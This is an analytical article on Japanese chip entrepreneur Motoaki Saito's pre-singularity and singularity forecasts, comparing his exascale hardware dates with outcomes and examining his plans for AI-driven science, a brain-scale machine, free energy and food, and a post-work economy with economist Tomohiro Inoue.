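# Motoaki Saito on Superintelligence and the Human Future

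## Who Saito is and what the pre-singularity forecast said

Motoaki Saito (齊藤元章, born in 1968) is a Japanese physician and chip entrepreneur who founded the supercomputer company PEZY Computing. In books, talks and interviews between 2015 and 2017, he forecast that the next generation of supercomputers would transform society within a decade or so, before machines became more intelligent than people. He called this transformation the "pre-singularity". He expected the singularity, when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and drives further progress, to follow by 2030. That was fifteen years earlier than the best-known forecast, by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil.

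Saito was building the kind of machine his forecast depended on, so he gave dates for chips and computers as well as for the future of society. The hardware dates have all passed, and anyone can compare them with what happened.

### The career behind the forecast

Saito started out as a radiologist. He had been developing complex hardware for 20 years when he spoke at a conference on AI and the singularity in Tokyo in September 2015, according to *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a two-part report in Dentsu-ho, the magazine of the advertising company Dentsu. He had founded PEZY in January 2010. Its name combines the metric prefixes peta, exa, zetta and yotta, each a thousand times the one before. The company designed manycore processors, which split a calculation among many small computing units. Its PEZY-SC of 2014 had 1,024 of these units on a piece of silicon about two centimetres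 square.

Sister companies supplied the other parts of the machine. UltraMemory, founded in November 2013, developed stacked memory chips. Twenty of its 35 staff in mid-2016 came from Elpida Memory, a Japanese chipmaker that had gone bankrupt, according to a symposium talk at the research institute RIKEN, Saito (2016), *進化し続ける液浸冷却スパコン「Shoubu（菖蒲）」の現在と将来構想*. ExaScaler, founded in April 2014, cooled the circuit boards by immersing them in liquid. Deep Insights followed in June 2016 to design an "AI engine", Saito's term for hardware built only to run AI. A fifth firm, Infinite Curation, is listed in his slides for a March 2017 symposium, Saito (2017), *日本独自技術によりプレ・シンギュラリティ、シンギュラリティ実現を目指す、研究開発型ベンチャー企業群の取り組み*. The title describes the group as ventures working to bring about the pre-singularity and the singularity with Japanese technology. The other four firms then had about 100 employees in total.

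PEZY had developed its first supercomputer in seven months and its second in four. In 2015, machines with its processors took the top three places on the Green500, a list that ranks supercomputers by calculations per watt rather than speed. The most efficient, RIKEN's Shoubu, performed 7.03 billion calculations a second per watt. Power consumption was a main obstacle to building much larger machines. At Shoubu's rate, a computer 100 times as fast as Japan's K computer, the country's fastest at the time, would have drawn about 142 megawatts.

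Saito set out his forecast at length in *エクサスケールの衝撃* (2015), a 587-page book with the English title *The Singular Impact of Exa-Scale Computing on Us*. Two years later the same publisher, PHP, issued a 254-page extract as *プレ・シンギュラリティ* ("The Pre-Singularity"). In the 2015 subtitle, next-generation supercomputers open the door to a new world. The 2017 subtitle lists artificial intelligence before them, although the text came from the older book. A third book, *人工知能は資本主義を終焉させるか* ("Will Artificial Intelligence End Capitalism?"), written with the economist Tomohiro Inoue, came out in November 2017.

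Saito also sat on a 2016 government task force on Japan's prospects and reforms up to 2030. The Cabinet Office's membership list, *2030年展望と改革タスクフォース委員名簿*, shows eleven members, including economists, a mayor and expert members of the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy.

### Exascale, the singularity and the pre-singularity

An exascale computer performs at least 10^18 floating-point calculations a second, or one exaflops. (A floating-point calculation is one step of arithmetic on numbers that may be very large, very small or fractional.) The K computer ran at about 10 petaflops, or 10^16 calculations a second, so Saito usually described exascale as "100 times K".

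In his 2017 slides, Saito explained that factor of 100 in two ways. A calculation that takes 100 years would take one year. More important, he thought, a computer could handle problems 100 times as complex, such as a detailed simulation of an entire fusion reactor. He added that a mouse's brain running 100 times faster would be no more intelligent. So by 2017, at least, he did not simply equate speed with intelligence, and his first claim about exascale machines was about science and engineering.

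Tsukamoto (2015), in *人類とICTの未来* ("The Future of Humanity and ICT"), explained the singularity to Japanese computer scientists in terms of intelligence. First, computers, or people whose minds computers have enhanced, surpass the abilities of today's humans. That intelligence then takes over the work of advancing science, and the curve of progress, which had risen gradually, bends sharply upward at the point called the singularity. Tsukamoto considered the second step inevitable once the first had happened.

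Kurzweil dated the singularity to about 2045. Japanese readers knew the date largely through a 2012 book on the "2045 problem" by Takuya Matsuda of Kobe University. In *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*, Matsuda (2014) also repeated Kurzweil's prediction that AI would become conscious around 2029. According to the first part of Dentsu-ho's report, Matsuda gave the same year for human-level AI and told the young people in the Tokyo audience that Saito would build the hardware and they should write the software.

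In Saito's pre-singularity (*zen-tokuiten* in Japanese), a burst of scientific progress comes first, from calculating power alone, and superhuman intelligence comes later, which reverses Tsukamoto's order. At the Tokyo conference, Saito used the word for the world of limitless productivity and greatly improved medicine that next-generation supercomputers would create within ten years. In his 2017 slides, he put it next to a second term, "social singularity", meaning the point at which society's basic problems are solved. Both terms appeared under a list of problems taken from China's five-year plan: energy, food, military security, medicine, and pollution and natural disasters. Neither description includes a measurable threshold, such as a price of energy or a death rate, so it would be hard to say whether the pre-singularity had arrived by a given year.

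### The law of accelerating returns

Saito took his confidence about the pace from Kurzweil. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Kurzweil extended it to technology in general and called the result the law of accelerating returns, as Matsuda (2012) explained in *技術的特異点* ("The Technological Singularity"). The law holds that many technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Saito endorsed it in Tokyo, based on his experience as a developer. He also had an example of this feedback from his own trade. In the 2017 slides, he wrote that supercomputers were becoming so complex, and Moore's law was so near its end, that engineers would need the next generation of machines to design the one after it.

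He put numbers on the law as well. Compared with the Intel 4004 of 1971, the first commercial microprocessor, performance had grown by a factor of one trillion by 2011, Dentsu-ho has him saying, and at that pace the factor would reach 1,126 trillion by 2021. The second figure is oddly precise, and the reason is simple arithmetic:

- 2^40 = 1.0995 × 10^12, or about one trillion
- 2^50 = 1.1259 × 10^15, or about 1,126 trillion

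The numbers come from a rule of one doubling a year starting in 1971, which gives forty doublings in forty years and fifty in fifty, not from a comparison of actual machines. Dentsu-ho's English text is an automatic translation, poor in places (the K computer becomes "kio"), but a translation error is unlikely to have produced two powers of two. The translation of "performance" is less certain, and whether the claim is true depends on what that word refers to.

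The quantity said to double every year cannot be the speed of a single chip. The 4004 carried out roughly 92,000 simple instructions a second. Saito's own PEZY-SC, in 2014, was rated at 1.5 trillion floating-point calculations a second, about 16 million times as many. One doubling a year would have required a factor of 8.8 trillion by then. This comparison is unfair to the newer chip, since the 4004 worked on four bits at a time and needed many instructions for one floating-point calculation. But even if we count each floating-point calculation as a thousand instructions, the PEZY-SC falls short by a factor of more than 500.

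The number of transistors doesn't fit either. The 4004 had 2,300, and the largest processors of 2011 had between two and three billion. That is about a millionfold growth in forty years, or one doubling every two years. Matsuda gives the doubling time in Moore's law as "one to two years", but doubling every year for forty years would give about a trillionfold growth.

We can reach the trillion by comparing an entire supercomputer with one early chip. The K computer, at 10.5 petaflops in 2011, performed about 110 billion times as many operations a second as the 4004, and the factor passes a trillion if each of K's calculations counts as ten of the older chip's instructions. This is probably the most charitable reading, but it mixes two kinds of growth. Chips became faster, and K's builders also wired together more than 80,000 of them, which took money and electricity. K was only a few hundred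 million times as fast as the CDC 7600, the fastest computer of 1971.

A simpler test of Saito's rule leaves out the 4004. The rule required a 1,024-fold increase between 2011 and 2021. The fastest machine on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers by speed, was K at the end of 2011 and its Japanese successor Fugaku, at 442 petaflops, in 2021. Fugaku was 42 times as fast as K, which is one doubling about every 22 months. That is still fast exponential growth, but the difference in doubling time compounded, and after one decade the forecast was too high by a factor of 24.

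### How the dates moved

In the 2015 book, Saito expected an exascale computer by 2020 and the pre-singularity about ten years after that. At the Tokyo conference that September, he still expected the computer by 2020 if there was enough funding.

By the following year he considered this timeline outdated. In a 2016 interview with Kentaro Watanabe, which survives online as a repost, Saito said an exascale machine would exist before the end of 2018 and the pre-singularity would then probably take less than five years instead of ten. He saw a considerable chance of reaching it by 2025 and expected the singularity by 2030.

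He gave Watanabe two reasons. China was preparing three exascale systems for 2019 and 2020, and AI had advanced much faster than he had foreseen when he wrote the book, which was mainly about hardware. He now planned to have an AI engine 1,000 times faster than those of 2016 ready in 2018, and to pair it with an exascale computer from 2019. The engine would propose scientific hypotheses and the computer would test them. This pairing, which he had not thought of when he wrote the book, accounts for most of the change in the timetable, since the exascale machine moved forward by only two years while the pre-singularity moved by about five. The 2025 date also depended on public understanding spreading from the ground up and on a push from the country's leaders.

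The new hardware date closely matches the doubling rule. An exaflops is 95 times K's speed in November 2011, or a little under seven doublings, which would take until the middle of 2018 at one doubling a year. Saito may have based the date on his engineering plans rather than the doubling rule. In his March 2017 slides, he wrote more cautiously that 100 petaflops in 2017 and more than one exaflops in 2018 were "technically" possible, and that his group aimed to run the world's first exaflops machine.

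By his own specifications, a one-exaflops machine would have needed about 244,000 of the PEZY-SC2 processors his group released in 2017, and about 67 megawatts at the efficiency he expected of a full system. The planned PEZY-SC3 would have cut this to 46,000 processors and 25 megawatts, but it needed a more advanced manufacturing process and had not yet been built.

### What happened to the hardware

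| Saito's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 petaflops in 2017 | PEZY's largest machine, Gyoukou, reached 19.4 petaflops in November 2017 |
| One exaflops in 2018 (in the book, 2020) | Fugaku led the TOP500 in 2020 with 442 petaflops; Frontier, in the United States, passed one exaflops in 2022 |
| PEZY-SC4 chip in 2020, with 16,192 cores | PEZY presented the PEZY-SC4s in 2025, with 2,048 cores |

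Gyoukou was a considerable achievement for a group of this size. It was the fourth-fastest computer in the world (Feldman, 2017, *President of PEZY Computing Arrested, Charged with Fraud*), though it had a fifth of the speed that Saito had called possible for that year. On 5 December 2017 Tokyo prosecutors arrested him on suspicion of defrauding a state research agency of ¥431 million in subsidies (The Japan Times, 2017), and his public role as a forecaster ended. In July 2018 the Tokyo District Court gave his colleague Daisuke Suzuki a suspended sentence over about ¥653 million and concluded that Saito had issued the instructions. Saito's own trial was still under way (The Japan Times, 2018).

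No one can know how far the group would have got with Saito in charge, so the rest of the industry is a fairer test of his forecasts. Governments with far larger budgets also failed to put an exascale machine on the TOP500 in 2018 or 2020. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first on the list, in 2022. That was four years after Saito's revised date and two years after the older, more cautious date in his book. China had stopped entering its largest machines, so it may have had an unranked exascale machine earlier.

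Saito counted both intervals from the arrival of exascale computing, so a delay in that arrival also pushes back his forecast date for the pre-singularity. Counting from 2022, the book's ten years end in 2032, and the interview's "less than five" years end by 2027.

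## How AI was to pass human understanding

Saito described two ways very fast computers could lead to something beyond human intelligence. In the 2016 interview with Kentaro Watanabe and in his slides of March 2017, he wanted AI to invent scientific hypotheses and a supercomputer to test them, until together they reached theories no person could have built. In his Tokyo talk of September 2015, he described a more direct plan, which was to build a machine with as many neurons and synapses as a human brain. He presented the two plans separately, but a remark he made in 2017 suggests he might have needed the first to complete the second.

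### The hypothesis-verification loop

The idea came to him fairly late. Saito (2015), in *Peta/Exa/Zetta/Yotta … PetaFLOPS and beyond*, a talk from February of that year, listed the work he expected his processors to do, including particle physics, protein analysis, fusion and earthquake prediction. AI shared the last heading with cloud computing, and the only entry under it was "various". By the time he spoke to Watanabe, AI had moved to the centre of the plan, in a hypothesis-verification loop with four steps:

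1. AI extracts patterns from data. Saito thought that AI was already doing this when it won at shogi and Go or diagnosed an illness that doctors had missed. An AI engine 1,000 times faster would do it across a vast range of natural and social phenomena.
2. The AI compares the patterns with one another and finds regularities among them. Saito was certain that new ones would turn up, and he counted each new regularity as a hypothesis.
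3. An exascale computer tests each hypothesis by building the experiment in a virtual physical space.
4. Most hypotheses fail. Perhaps one in 100 survives, or one in 10,000. The system rejects or revises the rest, and the AI proposes more.

In his March 2017 slides, Saito added a third machine, a "quantum neural network" for combinatorial optimisation, or finding the best of an enormous number of combinations, such as the shortest route through many towns. In its report of the symposium, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) described the machine as a form of quantum computing. Saito did not explain what it would optimise. The step comes after testing on the slide, so he may have meant it to refine the hypotheses that survived, but it could equally have chosen which hypotheses to run. He left it out of the interview, and the loop works without it.

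Saito chose simulation because, he argued, testing more advanced hypotheses by experiment requires larger and more precise equipment, and more money, people and time. His example was gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Physicists had the hypothesis for a century before they detected the waves directly in September 2015. If an AI proposed hypotheses by the thousand, nobody could build an experiment for each.

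He also expected the hypotheses to be so complex that people probably wouldn't understand most of them. (The Japanese, *sono ōku*, could also mean "many of them".) As a comparison, he asked how many people understand Einstein's relativity. The comparison is weaker than the claim, because thousands of physicists understand relativity and teach it, while a theory that nobody could follow would be new. Saito thought the loop would verify such theories, and eventually a unified field theory, a single account of gravity, electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces that physicists have sought for decades.

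### What a thousandfold speed-up gains

Saito gave no running times, so the following costs are assumptions. Suppose the AI proposes a million hypotheses and each takes one hour on a present-day machine:

- 1,000,000 hours ≈ 114 years
- on a machine 1,000 times faster, 1,000 hours ≈ 42 days

The scheme is attractive because a search that would take longer than a human lifetime could be finished in 42 days. But Saito wanted both to test more hypotheses and to simulate each one in more detail, and more detail leaves time for fewer hypotheses. If each of his very complex hypotheses needed 100 times as much calculation, the search would take more than 11 years.

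Errors are a bigger problem. If one hypothesis in 10,000 is true and the simulation wrongly passes 1% of the false ones, then out of a million hypotheses, 100 true ones survive along with about 10,000 false ones. A survivor therefore has only a 1% chance of being right. (If one in 100 is true, the chance is about half.) Someone then has to separate the true from the false by other means, and a laboratory that needed a week for each survivor would take almost two centuries. The supercomputer greatly reduces the number of hypotheses to test, but many still need the laboratory work that Saito hoped to do without.

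### What a simulation can test

A simulation contains only the laws that its programmers, or an AI, put into it. This is not a serious obstacle for many of Saito's examples. Physicists know the equations that govern the particles in a fusion reactor, but the calculation is too large for them to know how a particular reactor will behave. A hypothesis about the best shape for the magnets concerns the consequences of known laws, so a sufficiently detailed simulation can test it, within the limits of its approximations.

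A unified field theory would be a claim about the laws of physics themselves, and a simulation cannot test the laws it is programmed with. Gravitational waves, the example Saito chose, show this. Two colliding black holes give off waves in a simulation that uses Einstein's equations, but not in one that uses Newton's law, under which gravity acts instantly. Both programs can run perfectly. After a century of calculation, physicists still needed a detector with arms four kilometres long to find out which one describes our universe. Saito told Watanabe that the virtual experiment would be more precise than a real one. In a sense it would be, since it has no dust or vibration, but that precision is of no use if the simulation is programmed with the wrong laws.

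The best reply is that the loop could check its simulations against existing data. Einstein's theory passed a serious test this way in 1915, when it correctly accounted for the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known since 1859 that this shift was slightly larger than Newton's theory allows. Telescopes, particle colliders and gene sequencers have since produced far more data than anyone has fully examined. A unified theory could also gain support by correctly calculating quantities, such as the mass of the electron, that physicists now have to measure.

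The AI would have to predict data held back from it, however, not just reproduce the data from which it had drawn its patterns. In a discussion in the journal Kagaku among Okanohara, Takigawa and Orita (2024), Takigawa pointed out that engineers build machine-learning systems to fit observations, so a good fit alone does not make a system an explanation. The existing data may also lack the answer, because physicists expect a theory that unites gravity with the other forces to differ most clearly from present theories at energies about 10^15 times higher than their largest collider reaches.

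If no person understands a hypothesis, the AI that proposed it must also write the simulation that tests it. People would have trouble spotting a mistake in that simulation, which matters for human control of AI as well as for physics.

### AI-led science in 2026

In mathematics, researchers have closed a loop much like Saito's. An AI proposes a proof, and a program such as Lean checks every logical step. AlphaProof, a system built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used this method in 2024 to solve three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Researchers have since applied the method to open problems. A theorem follows from its axioms, so the checker doesn't need accurate information about the outside world. People can trust a proof without understanding all of it, provided they understand the statement it proves. Mathematicians read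 and scored AlphaProof's solutions, but this didn't really test Saito's expectation that machines would leave human understanding behind, because people could already solve Olympiad problems.

Progress in the natural sciences seems likely to be held up by laboratory work, because no program can settle a claim about nature without measurements. Saito seems to have underestimated how much testing would still have to happen outside a computer.

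Governments now plan to automate that part too. The American Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, combines supercomputers and AI agents with tools for autonomous experiments, according to a presentation by RIKEN (2026). Japan's science ministry, MEXT, similarly put real-time data and automated experiments alongside AI and simulation when it discussed the successor to the Fugaku supercomputer in *HPCI計画推進委員会 次世代計算基盤に関する報告書 最終取りまとめ ポイント* (2024).

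Saito's optimism about AI has lasted longer than his design for it. Segawa, Fujinami and Takenouchi (2024) reported in *ノーベル賞受賞者はAI？*, for the Asahi Shimbun, that Jun Seita, a team leader at RIKEN, imagined AI making 100 or 200 Nobel-class discoveries every morning. The same article has a photograph from a RIKEN project in Kobe, where AI and a robot found the best conditions for turning stem cells into eye cells, which required the robot to grow the cells.

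### 1H: a brain in 800 cubic centimetres

Saito's other plan, Dentsu-ho reported from the Tokyo conference, was to achieve the capability of one human being, which he defined as 1H, in a machine no larger than a person. He said the equivalent of a brain's neurons and synapses would in theory fit into 800 cubic centimetres, less than a cube with ten-centimetre sides. An interview with Takuya Matsuda in University Journal gives the numbers as 100 billion computing cores for the neurons and 100 trillion connections for the synapses.

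These figures leave eight cubic micrometres for each synapse. Saito planned to reach this density by stacking extremely thin layers of silicon and linking them with magnetic coupling, which passes signals between chips without wires. If each layer were four micrometres thick (an assumption), the block would contain 200 square metres of silicon, or two square micrometres per synapse. In the chips of the time, that area could store a dozen or so bits, so "in theory" was a fair description as far as space goes.

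At the power density of Saito's own PEZY-SC chip, which used 100 watts on about four square centimetres, the block would draw nearly 50 megawatts and give it off as heat. A human brain needs about 20 watts, as Takashi Kohno of the University of Tokyo noted at the 2017 JST symposium. To match that, Saito would have had to cut the power per unit of area by a factor of more than two million, and faster cooling could not have made up the difference.

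According to Dentsu-ho's *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015), he also presented plans for a six-litre supercomputer with circuits equivalent to 7.3 billion human brains, roughly the world's population. Six litres hold only seven or eight blocks of 800 cubic centimetres. The two claims agree if each block has the parts of one brain but counts as about a billion brains because it runs a billion times faster. The English text of Matsuda's interview does call the computer "more than 1000 million times faster", though this is a machine translation and may be a garbled ten million.

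If that is how Saito got his figure, it is hard to reconcile with his remark in 2017 that a mouse's brain would be no more intelligent if it ran 100 times faster. By the same reasoning, a human brain running a billion times faster would be no cleverer than a person. It would do over 30 years of thinking every second, but the count of 7.3 billion brains measures only the amount of thinking. Saito could answer that 1H at least starts from a human brain rather than a mouse's, but he specified this brain only by its number of parts.

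### Parts, wiring and learning

A simulation on a Japanese supercomputer shows that a large number of parts is not enough to produce thought. RIKEN (2013) described a run on the K computer that simulated 1.73 billion nerve cells and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1% of the brain's network. K took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The researchers had connected the cells at random to test the software and the machine, so the network lacked the structure needed for thought.

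The other simulation ran on Saito's hardware. In *Shoubuで実現するネコ一匹分の人工小脳*, Tadashi Yamazaki (2016) presented a model of a cat's cerebellum, the part of the brain that fine-tunes movement. The model had a billion neurons and ran in real time on 1,008 PEZY-SC chips. It reproduced a reflex in which the eyes follow a slowly moving scene. It had fewer neurons than the K network but did something recognisable, because neuroscientists know the wiring of the cerebellum fairly well and have a theory of how it learns. Yamazaki told his audience that there were no applications yet.

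Yamazaki's slides also show why neuron count is a poor measure of intelligence. About 80% of the human brain's neurons are in the cerebellum and only 19% in the cerebrum, which does most of what we call thinking. Yamazaki hoped to simulate a whole human brain on an exaflops machine, but nobody had a wiring diagram or learning theory for the cerebrum comparable to those he had used.

Saito acknowledged this gap in the panel discussion at the 2017 symposium, where he said that scientists still did not understand how the brain functions and wondered whether humans could ever work it out. He thought it would probably take next-generation supercomputers and AI engines. His two plans were therefore linked, since the hypothesis-verification loop might have to explain the brain before anyone could build a working 1H. He added that almost nobody knew what the brain's glial cells do, which was a problem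 for a design that counted only neurons and synapses. He also said that glial cells far outnumber neurons, but this was out of date, as Yamazaki's slides cite a 2009 paper that found roughly equal numbers.

To develop the software, Saito ended his Tokyo talk by inviting developers to join Project N.I., in which the N stood for New, Next, Nippon and Neuro, among other things, and the I for Intelligence. The project was meant to overtake the leading Western ones with Japanese hardware and software. Dentsu-ho calls it a "skunkworks" project, after the small, secretive Lockheed team that designed spy planes. Saito had named a history of that team as his favourite book, impressed that about ten people could do the main development of an advanced aircraft. This method suited PEZY, which knew what a processor was supposed to do, but it is less obviously suited to a problem for which nobody has a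 specification.

Yuji Ichisugi, a researcher at a national AI centre, told the same audience that human-like AI faced two obstacles: working out the brain's algorithms and reducing the cost of computation. Saito was working on the second. In the interview, his slides and the published accounts of his talks, he did not propose a learning algorithm for 1H or discuss what goals such a machine would have or who would decide them.

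Chuma, Imai and Kurokawa (2017) observed in *人的資本/Human Intelligenceと脳模倣型人工知能/Neuromorphic AI* that AI trained on large amounts of data had reached practical use by the end of 2017, but AI that imitated the brain had not. Later advances came mostly from the data-trained systems. These needed huge amounts of computing power, so Saito's emphasis on hardware was sounder than his choice of the brain as a blueprint.

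### Self-improvement and "superintelligence"

Many accounts of the singularity depend on machines that improve themselves. The idea was familiar in Japan at the time. An article published by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA, 2016) described a computer that surpasses humanity's intelligence and builds a better computer, which builds a better one in turn. Saito came closest to this when he wrote that engineers would need the next generation of supercomputers to design the one after it, but the engineers would still do the designing, using the computer as a tool. His loop improves theories about the world. He did not describe it rewriting its own AI, although an AI that explained the brain would presumably be useful for building a better AI.

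Saito also did not use the word "superintelligence" in the interview, the slides or the published accounts of his talks. In the JST report, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Ryoji Noyori used it in his closing speech. He mentioned predictions that a superintelligence would appear in 2045 and warned scientists that their 400-year-old way of doing research might become completely powerless. On the panel shortly before, Saito had spoken of new theories "beyond human knowledge", which the machines would discover. He said much less about what kind of minds the machines would be.

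## The life Saito expected people to lead

Saito promised that the pre-singularity would make energy, food, clothing and housing free, end the need for work and money, and stop people from ageing. He made these promises in an article that survives as a repost on a shopping blog, ゴマボンSHOP's *The future of technology テクノロジーが語る未来 エネルギー、衣食住も無料化!?* (2021). The repost doesn't give the original date, but Saito wrote the article when Shoubu had topped the latest Green500 list for the third time running, which places it between June and November 2016. Each promise depends on the one before it, but Saito gave a mechanism for only some of them.

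### Free energy

Saito's predictions start with nuclear fusion, in which light atoms join and release energy. According to the article, bringing small fusion reactors to market would take five to ten years. Saito said that a computer 100 times as fast as K could run the simulations for a commercial reactor in only a few months. In his March 2017 slides, he added that engineers could then simulate the whole reactor repeatedly.

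This mechanism is sensible. A large fusion experiment can take decades to build, so engineers save a lot of time whenever they reject a bad design on a computer. They would still have to build the reactor and find out how its walls withstand years of radiation, and ten years after the article, nobody sells a fusion reactor.

The article also mentions artificial photosynthesis, which stores the energy of sunlight as fuel, and heat storage that would return 99% of the energy put into it. Neither these technologies nor fusion would make energy free. A fusion reactor would use very little fuel, but its owners would still have to pay for the reactor, repairs and power lines. Solar and wind power still have a price even though sunlight and wind are free. Saito explained how a supercomputer could help make energy plentiful, but not how its price would fall to zero.

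### Food, clothing and housing

Plant factories grow crops indoors under LED lamps. In 2016 they produced little besides lettuce, because running and cooling the lamps takes a lot of electricity. Saito argued that if electricity were free, the factories could also grow grain and fruit, along with clean feed for raising animals and fish on the same site. This is the best-explained step in the article, because he started from the reason plant factories were losing money.

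The amount of energy is enormous, though. Suppose 2% of the electricity ends up as energy in the food (a rough assumption):

- One person's food: 2,400 kilocalories a day ≈ 2.8 kWh
- Electricity to grow it: 2.8 ÷ 0.02 = 140 kWh a day
- For 125 million people: about 6,400 TWh a year

Japan generates about 1,000 TWh of electricity a year. Growing food for its people this way would take more than 700 large reactors, not counting feed for animals.

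Plant factories would supply cotton and silk for clothing. People would also stop burning oil for energy, which would leave plenty for synthetic fibres. That explains why the raw materials might become very cheap, but people or machines would still have to weave the cloth and sew it.

Saito based his argument about housing on land. He said that only 17% of Japan is flat, with 5% used for housing and 12% for farming. If farms moved into high-rise plant factories, the flat land available for housing would more than triple. Land prices would fall, and many plots outside prime locations would cost nothing. The article does not explain how the house itself would become free.

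### The end of work and money

Once food, clothing and housing were free, people would no longer have to work to eat. Saito called this *furō* (不労, "not working"). Nobody would need money either, so it would inevitably disappear.

The argument is circular as it stands. Food has a price partly because farmers, engineers and lorry drivers want to be paid, and they would still want to be paid if electricity were free. Food can be free only if machines do nearly all of this work, so work has to end before the necessities become free, or at least at the same time. According to Dentsu-ho, Saito predicted in his 2015 Tokyo talk that productivity would increase infinitely and that AGI would follow, which is a possible answer. But the 2016 article goes from free energy to the end of work without explaining who or what would run the factories.

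Money also determines who gets scarce things. Saito's exception for prime land is an example, because more people want to live in central Tokyo than can fit there. Without prices, some other method, such as a lottery, a waiting list or an official's decision, would have to determine who lives there.

The article says nothing about how people would spend their time except that such a society would need completely new values, a new kind of dignity and new social foundations. Saito's ally Takuya Matsuda was more specific in his interview with University Journal. He wanted machines to do the work that slaves did in ancient Greece and Rome, while people enjoyed learning, sport and hobbies as the citizens there had.

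### Longer life

Saito's other *furō* is written 不老 and means "not ageing". His example was a woman who at 20 still looked like a child of 18 months, although she had no genetic or congenital abnormality. He thought next-generation supercomputers could find the cause by analysing proteins and metabolism much faster. The 2017 slides also describe the life sciences progressing from genes to proteins and then to metabolism.

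This is a way to investigate a rare condition. Saito did not explain how doctors would turn the cause into a treatment, or why the treatment would work on adults. The woman had not grown up, which is different from growing up and then staying young.

The protein research has gone well since then. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. It used AI trained on shapes that laboratories had already measured, rather than an exascale simulation. AlphaFold has helped biologists a great deal, but it has not stopped people from aging.

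### Inoue and the end of capitalism

In 2017, Saito and Tomohiro Inoue, a macroeconomist at Komazawa University, published a joint book titled "Will Artificial Intelligence End Capitalism?" Both had already answered that question. Saito had predicted that money would disappear, which would end capitalism. Inoue expected wages to disappear and capital to become more important than ever.

In the 2016 conference paper *The Second Great Divergence*, Inoue started from the usual model of a modern economy, in which production needs both capital (such as machines) and labour. If a country keeps adding machines without adding workers, each new machine adds less to output than the last, and growth eventually stops unless technology improves. Inoue used this to explain why mature economies such as Japan's grow by only 1% or 2% a year, while China and India, which were still building up their capital,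 grew by 7% or 10%.

AGI that fully replaced labour would remove this limit, because a country could then manufacture its workers too. Output would follow a simple equation, Y = AK, where Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is capital, including AI and robots. If people invest a share *s* of output, capital wears out at a rate δ and technology improves at a rate *g*, then:

- Capital grows at *s*A − δ
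- Output grows at *s*A − δ + *g*

A keeps rising, so the growth rate does too. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 20%, A starts at 0.35, δ is 5% and *g* is 1%. The economy then grows by 3% a year at first, 7.5% after 50 years and 15% after 100.

The result depends on AGI replacing labour completely. If even one essential task still needs people, there may be too few of them to keep up with the machines, which would slow growth again. The equation also leaves out land, energy and raw materials. Saito and Inoue fill gaps in each other's arguments. Inoue's AGI could do the work needed to provide Saito's free food and clothing, and Saito's fusion reactors could power Inoue's robots.

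They disagreed about what would happen on the way there. Saito expected necessities to become free before people stopped working, but Inoue expected people to lose their jobs while everything still had a price. In a 2016 book, Inoue argued that explosive growth was possible but that demand might not keep up with supply, which could cause a severe deflationary depression. He summarised the book in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("Work in the Society of 2050"), his 2026 slides for Japan's communications ministry. Hitachi (2016) reported on a lecture he gave in August 2016 with the phrase "explosive economic growth without employment" in its title.

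Many economists reply that earlier machines caused only local and temporary unemployment. Inoue (2025) answered in the magazine Ad Studies that AI becomes more like a person as it improves, whereas no improvement makes a steam engine behave like one. In the 2026 slides, he added that workers used to move from farms to factories and then to services, but that AGI would take over the next jobs before workers could move into them.

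As a remedy, Inoue proposes a basic income, which the state would pay to every individual regardless of earnings. He gives the example of ¥70,000 a month. Paying that to the whole population would cost about ¥100 trillion a year, roughly a sixth of Japan's GDP.

Saito's world without money would not need a basic income, but would need some other way to distribute goods. Somebody would own the reactors and the plant factories, and the 2016 article does not explain why the owners would give their products away. At the Tokyo conference, Yuji Ichisugi also said that human-like AI could bring infinite prosperity, but, in Dentsu-ho's account, only if society redistributed wealth properly and overcame the limits on resources. The account of Saito's talk includes no such conditions.

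Inoue has kept most of his position. The 2026 slides still put AGI around 2030, with a question mark, and general-purpose robots in the 2030s. By 2050, he thinks, a small minority will work in creative jobs, management, or care and hospitality, and most people will organise their lives around hobbies, housework, raising children and play. Inoue calls this a "post-labour society" and insists that people have value because they are alive, not because they are useful.

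Saito wanted to keep some human jobs partly because AI might run out of control, so people must continue to make the important decisions. But if they do, production still uses labour, and his own forecast for 2050 does not quite reach the extreme that Y = AK describes. Another reason, he argues, is that today's AI has no human-like will or experience of its own because it does not copy all the brain's neurons and synapses. By that reasoning, a working version of his 1H machine might have taken the remaining jobs too.

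### Computing power as national power

Saito told his Tokyo audience that a nation's power would come to equal the capability of its supercomputers, and then the performance of its AGI. According to the 2016 article, supercomputers would be national power in themselves because they would support a country's energy, food, clothing, housing and defence.

Japan was falling behind by this standard. In his March 2017 slides, Saito counted each country's machines on the TOP500:

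| List | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | 37 | 233 | 40 |
| June 2016 | 168 | 165 | 29 |
| November 2016 | 171 | 171 | 27 |

He forecast that by June 2017 China would have more machines than the United States, Europe and Japan combined. It had about 160, slightly fewer than the United States alone. A year later it had 206 and was well ahead of every other country, but still behind the three combined. The number of machines is a rough measure of capability anyway, although China was ahead on speed as well. Its Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest computer from June 2016, was about nine times as fast as K. China was also Saito's model to some extent, since he took his five "grand challenges" from its five-year plan. (The 2016 article has a proposal for each of them except pollution and natural disasters.)

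According to Saito's 2016 slides for RIKEN, Japan's official successor to the K supercomputer was not due until 2022. Saito wanted his own companies to reach exascale four years earlier, with Japanese processors, memory and cooling. He noted in the slides that the same technology could be used in AI engines and to develop AGI. A lead in supercomputers could therefore become a lead in AGI.

Matsuda was blunter about the consequences of losing. He told University Journal that countries that missed the next industrial revolution would become developing countries. He put the ratio of spending by large American companies, Western governments and Japan at 1000:100:1.

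Inoue calls his version the "second great divergence" in his paper's title. The first took place in the nineteenth century, when Western countries industrialised and grew richer while much of Asia and Africa stagnated under their exploitation. He expects countries that adopt AGI early to pull ahead in the same way, and in the 2026 slides he writes that they will dominate the ones that stagnate.

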